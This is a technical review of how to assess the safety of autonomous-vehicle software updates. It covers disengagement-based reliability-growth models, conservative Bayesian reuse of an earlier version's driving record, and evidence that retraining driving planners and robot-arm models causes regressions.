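This is the most careful test of forecasts on the California data, but placing disengagements at random within each month makes them independent, so any clusters within a month would have been lost before the analysis began. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that records with too little detail about past failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

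From December 2017, the reports gave the date of every disengagement. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed two years of these records from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They modelled each car's disengagements as a Poisson process whose rate depended on the car's mileage and on a trend shared by the company's fleet. For the trend, they tried Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves and a spline, which is a flexible curve made of short joined pieces.

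Pan and colleagues later refitted the same data, using cleaned files from a public repository described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). They counted disengagements by company and month, and estimated a constant monthly percentage change. The table below gives both results as rates per million miles. The intervals in the last column are calculated from Pan and colleagues' reported standard errors.

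| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Rate at start and end (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change in rate, with 95% interval (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | about 100 to 50 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | about 200 to 50 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.19 million | about 10,000 to 100 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
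| Zoox | 58 | 0.10 million | about 600 throughout | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved at every company except Zoox. Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is fragile, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. The choice of curve is also uncertain. For Waymo, the three standard curves fitted almost equally well, and the spline fitted better than all three. Hong and colleagues judged the curves by their fit to the whole two years and did not test forecasts on withheld data. *Parameter Estimation of Jelinski-Moranda Model Based on Weighted Nonlinear Least Squares* (2015) shows the usual precaution of calculating the error separately for failures not used in the fit.

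Pan and colleagues found no clear improvement at Waymo. The variance of monthly counts was about twice what independent disengagements would produce at Waymo, and about three times at Pony AI. After allowing for this extra variation, they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from zero. Over two years, the interval in the table runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of almost 30%. They advised continued monitoring instead of a claim of progress. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* likewise cautions that growth models may give unreasonable results if the data show no growth trend.

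Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra variation may come from clustered months or from changes in the fleet and its routes. It would also arise if some releases were better than their predecessors and others worse. The public data do not identify the software version, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) had the same difficulty in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, a study of Waymo cars that entered service in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022. They had no information about software versions, so they selected cars that had started within a year of each other and assumed that all ran the same software. Disengagements attributed to software became more frequent at first, then declined after about six months. The power law can only rise or fall steadily, so it fitted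 this pattern badly, and Jäger and colleagues concluded that they could not use it to forecast.

Disengagements caused by perception errors showed no such improvement. The rate per day was almost constant after the first 100 days, and the rate per mile rose sharply among cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. A single trend for all disengagements would have mixed these two patterns.

### How the test driver affects the count

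Zhao and colleagues object that the disengagement rate does not measure safety, because it depends on the human driver as well as the software. A driver may take over unnecessarily because the traffic looks unfamiliar or the ride is uncomfortable. The driver and the software may also both miss a danger that causes no harm, so nobody records it.

As a policy improves, the driver may pay less attention to the road or trust the car more. Suppose the current version creates 100 dangerous situations per million miles. The driver takes over in 90 of them, and also takes over 60 times when there is no danger, for a total of 150 disengagements. A smoother candidate creates 120 dangerous situations per million miles, but the driver trusts it more and takes over in only 84 of them, plus 20 times when there is no danger. Disengagements have fallen by 31%, to 104, while the number of dangerous situations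 the driver missed has risen from 10 to 36.

Merkel defended disengagements as a plausible first measure of reliability. He thought their rate would probably correlate with the rate of accidents the software would cause without a driver, and argued that passengers would not accept a car that alarmed trained test drivers. He acknowledged that accident rates had not fallen over years of testing, but suggested this might be because there were few accidents and other drivers played a part in them. None of this establishes the relationship between disengagements and accidents that a safety claim would need, and an update could change that relationship, as it could for near misses.

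An outside analyst can do little to remove the unnecessary takeovers from the data. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which reviews earlier research, notes that disengagement reports are repetitive and often contain too little information to reconstruct what happened. It also describes a finding that software-initiated disengagements declined with experience while driver-initiated ones remained frequent, which researchers interpreted as a lack of trust. A combined total can therefore change because of the software, the drivers or both.

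Once a company removes the test driver, its disengagement rate does not clearly continue the earlier trend. Jäger and colleagues counted 14 disengagements in about 1.24 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars up to February 2024, or 11 per million miles. With test drivers, Waymo's rate had been 83 per million miles between 2017 and 2019. The driverless cars had nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so the lower rate does not mean that the software had become seven times safer.

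### Why a downward trend can include bad updates

Better monitoring could make disengagement data more reliable, but Zhao and colleagues raise a more general objection that would apply even to a perfect record of dangerous failures. Reliability can improve over many releases without improving at every one, so a growth model can forecast well for years and still be wrong about the latest version, which is the only forecast that matters for the release decision. The model's past accuracy is little evidence that it is right about that version, because most of its successful forecasts concern failures that occurred between updates or after harmless ones.

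Extrapolating the trend could support a safety claim if the developer had sound evidence that every update reduces the rate of dangerous failures. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet devised an argument to show this and that doing so may be infeasible. They suggest that simulation, restrictions on training, and tests of situations that earlier versions handled might help. But if those methods can show that a particular candidate is no worse than its predecessor, the developer can use that evidence directly and needs the trend much less.

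A developer who knows which version each car was running can also compare versions without the smooth curve. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the software version with every failure, so that an analyst can compare the rates before and after a change. At Waymo's rate of 83 disengagements per million miles, the formula in the previous section requires about 310,000 miles with each version to rule out a doubling of the rate, and three million to rule out a 25% increase. Waymo's extra variation would roughly double both distances. A large fleet can practically drive that far, but the comparison still covers disengagements, not crashes.

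### Planning tests and supplying a prior

Zhao and colleagues consider growth models useful for planning. In the power-law example, a developer might ask how far the fleet has to drive before the failure rate falls from 6 to 3 per million miles. The model gives a total of about 57 million miles if the same pattern of testing and repair continues. The estimate is very sensitive to the exponent β, with 0.5 giving 28 million miles and 0.7 giving 168 million. A developer can still use that range to set a budget, because a wrong forecast causes a delay instead of an injury. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) fits a Weibull growth model to two years of Waymo's disengagements and uses the result to plan further tests.

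An assessor could also use a growth model to set a prior belief about the candidate's failure rate. Zhao and colleagues consider this appropriate under two conditions. First, the data would have to cover the dangerous situations the car caused, including those that drivers missed and excluding unnecessary takeovers. Second, the model would have to be well calibrated at the level of confidence the assessor needs. Conservative Bayesian inference often starts from a strong belief that the failure rate is below a very small bound, so accurate median forecasts are not enough. Bounds that the model gives with 99% confidence, for example, would have to hold about 99% of the time.

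Researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence. By the 3/n rule, an assessor would need about 300 independent, error-free forecasts to show, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong less than 1% of the time. The relevant forecasts are those made immediately after an update, and each release provides only one, so a developer who released a new version every month would need 25 years to collect them. Even then, the assessor could observe only the distance to the next failure, which is weak evidence about whether the failure rate was below the bound.

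## How much of the old version's record can be carried over?

Growth models use the trend across many releases. A developer could instead take the current version's record alone and argue that it is also evidence about the candidate. Suppose the current version has driven 100 million miles without a fatal crash. The developer could count all of those miles as evidence for the candidate, or none of them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that current practice often takes one of these two extremes, and that neither is satisfactory when there are good but uncertain reasons to think a change did no harm.

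### Arguments between full reuse and full rejection

Engineers in several industries use "proven in use" arguments, which cite a system's long and successful service as evidence that it will be dependable in a new application. A strict assessor accepts such an argument only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged, which rules out almost every software update. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too severe. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare, so the old record remains relevant evidence. The difficulty is working out how much weaker that evidence is for the new version.

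European railway engineers argue instead that a changed system is "globally at least equivalent" to the one before it, and American medical-device makers argue that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Both arguments depend on how the two systems compare, which the assessor rarely knows for certain. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found no earlier formal treatment of such claims. They expressed them as a probability that the new system is no worse than the old one, the "no-worse-than" belief.

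Littlewood and colleagues show that using the probability distribution for the current version's failure rate as the prior for the candidate is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the candidate is no worse and thinks it might well be better. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability averages about one in 1,000, and the new system passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old system's distribution gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 in 100,000, but certainty that the new system is no worse supports only 2.6 in 100,000.

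An improvement can make a fault harder to find. For example, the old system might fail once in 100 tests and the new one once in 30,000. Running 100,000 tests would almost certainly expose the old system's fault but could miss the new one's.

### The worst case for a single version

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids such errors by using only beliefs the assessor can defend. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an operator that wants 95% confidence that its car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor states two beliefs before road testing begins. The first is that the car has a 90% probability of meeting an engineering goal of one hundredth of the human rate. The second is that no car can do better than one death in a million billion miles, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is.

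Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, because the 90% could lie at the goal or far below it, and the other 10% could be spread in any way above it. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim given the test results. When the record is clean, this worst prior contains only two failure rates. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because an even safer car would have been slightly more likely to produce the clean record. It puts the 10% just above the human rate, because a more dangerous car would probably have crashed.

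Let θ be the probability that the car meets the goal, ε the goal, p the rate in the claim, and n the number of miles without a death. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is then

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

In this example, the odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of 2.11. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by e^(p−ε), so the operator needs ln 2.11/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles. RAND's classical calculation gave 275 million. An assessor who starts with only a 10% probability that the goal is met needs 476 million, so the saving comes entirely from the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could be based on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar verification has proved right.

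The saving is also fragile, because a single death during the test would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior would then put the 90% at the lowest possible rate instead of at the goal, and a death is so unlikely at that rate that it would be strong evidence against the rate being that low. These beliefs also never support a claim stronger than the goal itself, however many miles the car drives.

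Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the stated beliefs represent the assessor's opinion. The two-point prior, under which a car can have only two failure rates, is just the least favourable way to complete those beliefs, and no assessor believes it literally. The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the average failure rate gives an optimistic answer when used to calculate confidence in an upper bound.

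### Adding the candidate

To cover an update, Zhao and colleagues keep the two beliefs about the current version and add a no-worse-than belief about the candidate, with probability φ. They make no separate assumption that the candidate meets the engineering goal. If both versions have clean records, the worst prior now contains three possibilities:

- With probability θ + φ − 1, both versions fail exactly at the goal rate.
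- With probability 1 − θ, both fail at just above the human rate.
- With probability 1 − φ, the current version is almost perfect and the candidate fails at just above the human rate.

Let N be the number of miles driven by the current version and n the number driven by the candidate. Treating the almost perfect rate as zero, the lowest possible confidence that the candidate is as safe as human drivers is G/(G + H + K), where

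G = (θ + φ − 1)e^(−ε(N + n)), H = (1 − θ)e^(−p(N + n)) and K = (1 − φ)e^(−pn).

The old miles N reduce H, because if both versions were poor, there would probably have been a death by now. Only the candidate's own miles can reduce K, in which the current version is excellent and the candidate is not. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

The table applies this formula with θ at 90% and the same 95% target. All distances are in millions of miles without a death.

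| No-worse-than belief | New miles needed with no old miles | New miles needed after 69 million old miles | Fewest new miles needed, however many old miles there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 79 | 19 | 0 |
| 95% | 112 | 72 | 16 |
| 90% | 144 | 117 | 85 |
| 80% | 194 | 177 | 161 |
| 50% | 310 | 303 | 297 |

Zhao and colleagues work through three of these cases. If the candidate is certainly no worse, the 69 million old miles count in full and it needs no further testing. With 1% doubt about that, it needs about 19 million new miles. With 80% doubt, they say it needs around 170 million, although their formula gives 177 million.

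The old record quickly becomes less useful as doubt about the update grows. At a 99% belief that the update is no worse than the old version, the 69 million old miles replace 60 million new ones. They replace 40 million at 95% and only 17 million at 80%. More old miles would help at 95%, but some new driving would always be needed. With these numbers, old miles alone can support the claim only if the belief is above about 95.8%.

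### Why extra old miles can count against the candidate

At a belief of 80%, the number of new miles needed falls as the old record grows, until the current version has driven about 358 million miles. After that, the number rises again without limit. A clean record that long begins to favour an almost perfect current version over one that merely meets the goal. In the worst prior, an almost perfect current version always comes with an inadequate candidate, so evidence that the current version is almost perfect is also evidence that the candidate is inadequate.

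The rise is too slow to matter much in practice here. Each additional 100 million old miles adds only about one million to the new miles required, and a fleet that covers two million miles a week takes about a year to drive 100 million. At a belief of 99%, the candidate needs no new miles if the current version has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles.

The 177 million miles required of the candidate are harder to accept, because the current version needed only 69 million to support the same claim. The candidate can also draw on that record and has an 80% chance of being at least as good, so an assessor might reasonably ask why it should not be judged from scratch. Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, and that the comparison is unequal because the current version starts with a 90% belief that it meets the engineering goal, while the candidate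 starts with only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

We can check this reply with the later formulas of Salako and colleagues, which let the assessor hold a separate 90% belief that the candidate meets the goal. With everything else unchanged, adding that belief lowers the requirement from 177 million miles to about 81 million. The missing belief explains most of the difference, but the candidate still needs 12 million more miles than it would if the assessor knew nothing about the current version.

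Those 12 million miles come from another strange possibility in the worst prior, a 10% chance that the candidate meets the goal and the current version is hopeless. The current version's first clean miles rule this out. Because the candidate meets the goal in that case, ruling it out lowers confidence in the candidate from 90% to 89%. The assessor cannot properly avoid this by ignoring the old miles, because the 69 million figure guarantees 95% confidence only for someone who does not know about them. But if the assessor is prepared to state one more belief, that a clean record for the current version never makes the candidate less likely to meet its goal, 69 million miles are enough.

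Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject the conclusion that an excellent old version implies an inadequate new one, since experience would not normally support it. When an analysis gives this result, they recommend looking for a belief that the assessor forgot to state or a mistake in translating the evidence into probabilities. They also warn that an absurd prior may be the limit of a series of plausible ones, in which case the assessor can't justify excluding it just because its consequences are unwelcome.

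### Claims of improvement that sound alike

The claim that the new version is no worse can be based on different kinds of evidence. Salako and colleagues compare several cases and find that they justify different mathematical claims.

A bug fix removes a known fault and leaves the rest of the program alone, so the new version's failure rate is probably no higher than the old one's. The reason for believing this does not depend on how reliable the old version was, so a long clean record for the old version does not weaken that belief.

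Adding an independent safety monitor gives a stronger argument. If the monitor can only stop the system safely, the new system fails dangerously only in situations where the old one also failed, so the rate of dangerous failures cannot rise under any operational profile. Some doubt remains because safety additions have occasionally caused failures.

Stress testing keeps the software the same and changes the conditions. The developer tests it with an unusually large share of difficult situations and argues that it will fail less often in ordinary service. The argument is sound if the situations within each type are the same as in service and the difficult types do cause more failures. Suppose wet nights make up 40% of encounters in testing and 10% in service. If the policy fails five times per 10,000 encounters on wet nights and once per 10,000 otherwise, the overall rate falls from 2.6 per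 10,000 in testing to 1.4 in service. If it instead fails once per 10,000 on wet nights and five times per 10,000 otherwise, the overall rate rises from 3.4 to 4.6. Known hardware limits can justify a claim about the actual system. When the developer knows only that earlier software tended to fail in such conditions, Salako and colleagues allow only a claim about expected failure rates.

A replacement may be built from scratch by a better process. Such processes usually produce better systems, but the new system might be unusually poor, or the old one might be unusually good. The evidence then supports only an overall belief that the new system is no worse than the old one, and that belief may be much weaker if the old system turns out to be excellent.

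These differences change how much testing is needed. Suppose the target is one death per 100 million miles, the goal is a hundred times stricter, the belief that the new version is no worse than the old is 95%, and the old version has driven 75.5 million miles without a death. If the 90% belief in the goal covers only the old version, the formulas require about 79 million miles from the new version. If it covers both versions, they require about 51 million. The result also depends on whether the 95% belief is that the new version is no worse, or that the new version is no worse and the old version meets the target. The second belief is stronger and supports more confidence. Salako and colleagues warn that choosing a form of belief because it gives the most favourable answer is unethical and dangerous.

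All these calculations assume that neither version has failed, but a bug fix often follows a failure during the test. Salako and Muhammad recall an analysis by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. With a uniform prior, a system has to pass 4,602 tests to show a 99% chance of passing the next 46. If it fails once before reaching that number, restarting requires another 4,602 tests. Keeping the record requires 9,229 in total, which always leaves more than 4,602 still to run. This allows for a repair that didn't work, but it still assumes that the repair did no harm.

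### Keeping the record of the unchanged parts

Even when an update replaces only one component, carrying over the evidence about the others can be hard. Popov (2013), in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, studied an old system that receives a new two-channel component, such as a sensor unit with a backup. The system has four parts: the two channels, their interface, and everything that stays the same. On each use, any combination of the four can fail, which gives 16 possible outcomes. A full Bayesian analysis therefore needs a joint prior over 15 separate probabilities, and few assessors could state one sensibly.

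Popov instead analyses small, overlapping views of the system and uses the detailed views to correct the coarser ones. In invented test cases, the corrected predictions were often but not always more accurate than the coarse model's. He also warns against assuming that components fail independently. Once that assumption is built into the model, no amount of evidence against it can correct the resulting error.

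A learned policy makes this kind of reuse harder, because a retrained network changes the inputs other components receive. An unchanged feature can then go wrong, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, since its earlier record covers only the old inputs. Evidence about brakes or tyres should carry over better if the new policy does not brake much harder or more often.

### The extension of August 2026

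Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the two-version calculation to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

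After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Additional winter evidence has less and less effect because the no-worse-than belief limits how much it can contribute.

The confidence levels look too high. The paper omits its proof and refers to earlier work, but the formula of Salako and colleagues for the same beliefs gives only about 83% and 85%. The higher level, 89.9%, cannot be a guaranteed minimum, because a prior can satisfy all three stated beliefs and give a confidence of only 84.7%. One such prior has a 70% chance that the car fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons, a 10% chance that it fails just over once in 1,000 in both, a 10% chance that it never fails in winter and fails just over once in 1,000 in summer,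 and a 10% chance that it always fails in winter and fails once in 10,000 in summer. The exchange rate is less affected, since the earlier formula suggests that the winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones.

A change of season is also an easier case than an update, because the software's response to each scenario stays the same and weather records can show that summer has fewer adverse scenarios. Retraining changes the responses, and weather records can't show whether the new ones are safer or less safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

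### What could support the belief for a retrained network?

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified the belief that a new version is no worse than the old one, although engineers often use this belief informally. They suggest that evidence for it could come from the record of earlier repairs, the architecture of the new system, and automated analysis of the old and new programs. For a bug fix, they propose 50% as a cautious value, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to harm it. In the example above, a 50% belief would require 303 million new miles, which is more than RAND calculated would be needed with no prior belief.

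A retrained network is more like a replacement built from scratch than a bug fix, because training can change any of the network's responses. A clean record for the current version may therefore lower confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose half of all training runs produce a policy that fails once in 10,000 encounters, and the other half produce one that fails once in 1,000. Before any testing, the chance that a new policy is no worse than the current one is 75%. If the current version then completes 2,000 encounters without a failure, it is probably one of the safer policies, and the chance that its replacement is no worse falls to 57%.

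In practice, the developer would not know how often training succeeds, and the same clean record would be some evidence that it usually does. Nuclear engineers have used two-stage Bayesian models to make this kind of inference, first using the records of several systems to judge the process that produced them. Littlewood and colleagues see two difficulties: the assessor has to state a prior for the quality of the process, and has to show that the systems are similar enough to be treated as products of the same process, which is especially hard for software.

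A developer could instead count how many earlier updates were no worse than the versions they replaced. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates are harmful, the developer would need 59 comparable updates with none harmful, or 93 with one harmful. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 with none harmful. The developer would also have to determine reliably whether each update was harmful. For injury crashes, a fleet the size of Waymo's in 2025 would not provide enough data to do that before the next release. The method is therefore practical only for more common failures, and the developer would have to argue that an update that doesn't make those failures worse doesn't make crashes worse either.

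It is also unclear which updates are comparable. The number of altered weights is a poor guide to how safe an update is, as Li and colleagues' results with adapters showed. The argument from an added monitor doesn't transfer easily to retraining either, because it requires the underlying policy to stay the same, and retraining changes the mistakes that the monitor has to catch.

Testing the candidate directly against the current version is a more promising source of evidence that the candidate is no worse. Clean driving by the candidate also helps. Littlewood and colleagues prove that each test it passes either raises the belief that it is no worse or leaves that belief unchanged. But the evidence has to be precise enough to distinguish a 1% chance that the update is worse from a 5% chance. In the example with 69 million old miles, a belief of 99% leaves 19 million miles to drive, while a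 belief of 95% leaves 72 million.

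## Does retraining make a policy worse at things it could already do?

How confident engineers can be that an update is no worse than the current version depends partly on how much behavior the update can change. An engineer who edits a conventional program can often list the functions that use the altered code and retest those. The list may be incomplete, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed, but it reduces how much needs retesting. Engineers cannot make such a list for a neural network, because the same weights help produce its output in every situation.

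### How fixing one situation changes another

An invented policy with only two weights shows the effect. It sets how many seconds before reaching an obstacle the car starts to brake, using the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is 1 whenever there is an obstacle ahead, and x₂ is 1 if the road is also wet. With weights of 5 and 2, the car brakes 5 seconds ahead on a dry road, which is correct, but only 7 seconds ahead on a wet road, where it needs 9. The developer then retrains the policy on wet roads only. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. Both weights have the same effect on wet roads, so it raises each by 1. The car now brakes the correct 9 seconds ahead on wet roads, but it brakes 6 seconds ahead on dry roads, which is too early.

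The same thing happens in a network with millions of weights. Its gradient, ∇f, lists how much the output f would change for a small change in each weight. A small training step on situation A changes the output in situation B by approximately

η × e × (∇f(A) · ∇f(B)),

where η is the step size, e is the error in A, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the braking example, this sum is 2 for wet roads with themselves and 1 for wet roads with dry ones, so braking on dry roads shifts half as far. Situation B stays the same only if the sum is zero, and a developer can check that only for situations already on record. The spread can also be useful. If the car had been braking too late on dry roads as well, training on wet roads would have helped with both.

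### Regressions behind a better average

A network can lose earlier abilities when it trains on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Regressions can also appear when the training data stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied image classifiers and counted "negative flips", images that the old network classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse. The change in the overall error rate is the share of negative flips minus the share of positive flips, so it can be small even when there are many of both.

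In one comparison, two networks of the same design started from different random weights and trained on the same images. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5.2% of images and correct about as many. Replacing a much older design with a far more accurate one still introduced new errors on 3% of images.

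Yan and colleagues reduced these flips with focal distillation, which penalises the new network for departing from the old network's outputs, especially on images the old network classified correctly. When they retrained a network of 12 million weights, the method cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving the correctly classified images more weight in training was less effective on its own, and on a second set of images it increased flips from 7.8% to 11.1%. Averaging the outputs of many networks brought flips down to 1.7%, but took about 16 times as many weights. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) develops the approach for updates that add new classes of image. None of these methods eliminated the flips. A driving policy is harder to protect this way, because there is rarely a single correct output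 to preserve.

### ContinualDrive

Li and colleagues tested for regressions in driving with the ContinualDrive benchmark. They used two published planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and real traffic recordings from the nuPlan dataset. They divided about 414,000 training samples into seven scenario groups, retrained each planner on one group at a time, and compared the results with the starting version, which represented the version in service.

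The study compared four ways of updating. The first retrains every weight, and the second trains only adapters. The third also trains adapters but adds replay, mixing in up to 512 stored samples from each earlier group. The fourth replaces replay with gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that would most affect earlier groups. Each method ran on both planners with the groups in one order, in that order again with a different random seed, and in reverse, for 24 runs in total.

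Li and colleagues then tested each finished planner in two ways. The open-loop test measured the distance between its planned path and the recorded path. In the closed-loop test, the planner drove a simulated car for 20 seconds, so its early decisions affected what happened later. The closed-loop test had 64 scenarios, 56 of them from the seven training groups. They ran it once with other road users repeating their recorded movements and once with simulated vehicles that reacted to the car. Each time they calculated an overall driving score and a pass rate. A pass required no at-fault collision, no driving off the road or in the wrong direction, and a minimum amount of progress.

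Each of the 24 runs was compared with its starting version on two scores in two kinds of traffic, and none of the 96 confidence intervals showed an improvement. PlanTF's open-loop error improved in 6 of its 12 runs, but its closed-loop scores fell in all 12. In the first run with replay, for example, its average distance from the recorded path shrank from 3.56 to 3.03 metres while its driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. With recorded traffic, the confidence interval for the change in driving score excluded zero in only seven of the 12 runs, so not every fall was statistically clear.

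For runs with recorded traffic, the table shows how many scenarios each update lost (the starting version passed but the final version failed) and gained (the reverse). PlanTF's starting version passed 32 of the 56 scenarios, and Diffusion Planner's passed 48.

| Update method | PlanTF, first run | PlanTF, second seed | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 lost, 4 gained | 17 lost, 4 gained | 12 lost, 2 gained | 14 lost, 3 gained |
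| Adapters | 12 lost, 4 gained | 17 lost, 5 gained | 10 lost, 5 gained | 28 lost, 2 gained |
| Adapters with replay | 9 lost, 5 gained | 10 lost, 4 gained | 9 lost, 8 gained | 1 lost, 2 gained |
| Adapters with projection | 9 lost, 3 gained | 15 lost, 6 gained | 7 lost, 6 gained | 1 lost, 3 gained |

Across its 12 runs, PlanTF lost 146 passes and gained 56. Replay lost the fewest overall, but its pass rate understated the losses in its reverse-order run. The number of passes fell only from 32 to 31, although the planner failed nine scenarios that it had previously passed. Some of this turnover is random, since two seeds of the same method gave different results on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenarios. That makes it harder to attribute a particular regression to the new data, but the regression affects road users the same way whatever its cause.

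### Which earlier version to compare with

Studies of forgetting usually compare a network's final score on each task with its score just after it learned that task. This measure, called backward transfer, leaves out any harm done before or during that learning. For seven groups, the change from the starting version is

final change = change by the time each group was learned + 6/7 × backward transfer.

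The factor is 6/7 because the last group has had no time to be forgotten. Averaged over PlanTF's 12 runs, backward transfer in the driving score was only −0.007 (interval −0.096 to +0.086), so there was no detectable forgetting by the usual measure. But the score had already fallen by 0.130 when each group was learned, and it finished 0.135 below the starting version (interval −0.228 to −0.047).

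Comparing an update only with the version immediately before it can mislead in the other direction. In the first run with adapters, PlanTF's last update raised its driving score by 0.179. Among the 48 scenarios outside the group it was training on, it gained 13 passes and lost none. A developer who looked only at that step would have seen a clear success, but the planner still scored 0.150 below its starting version because the update had repaired only some of the damage from earlier ones.

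The order of the updates also affects how much damage is visible after the last one. With adapters alone, training on a group labelled "stationary in traffic" made Diffusion Planner drive much worse in the other groups. When this group came last, the driving score dropped by 0.468 in one update, and replay prevented nearly all of the damage. When it came earlier, the next update largely undid the damage, so replay appeared to make little difference by the end. But if each update had been released, cars would have used the damaged version until the next one.

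### How far the driving results can be trusted

Li and colleagues simulated the series of updates by rearranging existing recordings instead of following a fleet over time, and they tested planning without perception. They also trained PlanTF's starting version themselves. It was a weak planner that failed 24 of the 56 scenarios, and it had already been trained on two of the seven groups. For Diffusion Planner, they started from the published weights but retrained without the weight averaging that had produced them, which may have contributed to that planner's collapse.

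The groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. In five of the seven, fewer than 5% of the training samples had the scenario label the group was named after. The training samples for the passenger pick-up and drop-off group came only from car parks, although most of its tests took place at the kerb.

The closed-loop panel was too small to detect modest changes. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change in driving score only if the change was at least about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. For Diffusion Planner with replay, the interval in the first run was −0.042 to +0.062 with recorded traffic and −0.111 to +0.019 with reacting traffic. With a non-inferiority margin of 0.05, this planner would have passed with recorded traffic and failed with reacting traffic. Li and colleagues later tested the eight first-run planners on 630 scenarios from the training groups,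 and all eight scored below their starting versions. Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.820 with recorded traffic, against 0.851 for its starting version.

Much of the loss came from training on one group at a time, but training on all the groups together brought no clear improvement over the original. When Li and colleagues retrained PlanTF's full network on all seven at once, its driving score was 0.480, well above the 0.258 it reached one group at a time but still below the original 0.528. With adapters, Diffusion Planner's score recovered from 0.318 to 0.822, almost exactly where it started. A few later runs with LoRA, another kind of small added module, finished slightly above the starting version, but their gains of at most 0.022 with recorded traffic and 0.035 with reacting traffic were too small to distinguish from chance on the panel.

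Li and colleagues kept the last version from each training run without selecting the best one. Their experiment shows that regressions are common in such unselected candidates and that open-loop error does not reliably reveal them. The runs do not measure the failure rate of commercial updates, because a competent developer would reject a planner that had visibly collapsed.

### Robot arms

Experiments with robot arms show even larger losses, but they also provide the best evidence that the losses are avoidable. These robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on real robots in two series of tasks, five with one arm and five with two. They scored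 each task from 0 to 100 for how much of it the robot completed.

After the robot had learned the five single-arm tasks in turn, its average score was 31.4, compared with 86.9 for separate models trained on one task each. Its score on the second task was zero. With replay, the average rose to 97.2. Training on all five tasks together, with the same amount of computing, gave an average of 82.6 but a score of 33.3 on one task that a dedicated model completed perfectly, so having all the data available did not protect every skill.

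*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) found a similar collapse in simulation. After training on new tasks, the policy reached 93% success on them, but its success rate on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them. Mixing in demonstrations generated by the earlier policy reduced this decline, which is useful when the original training data are no longer available.

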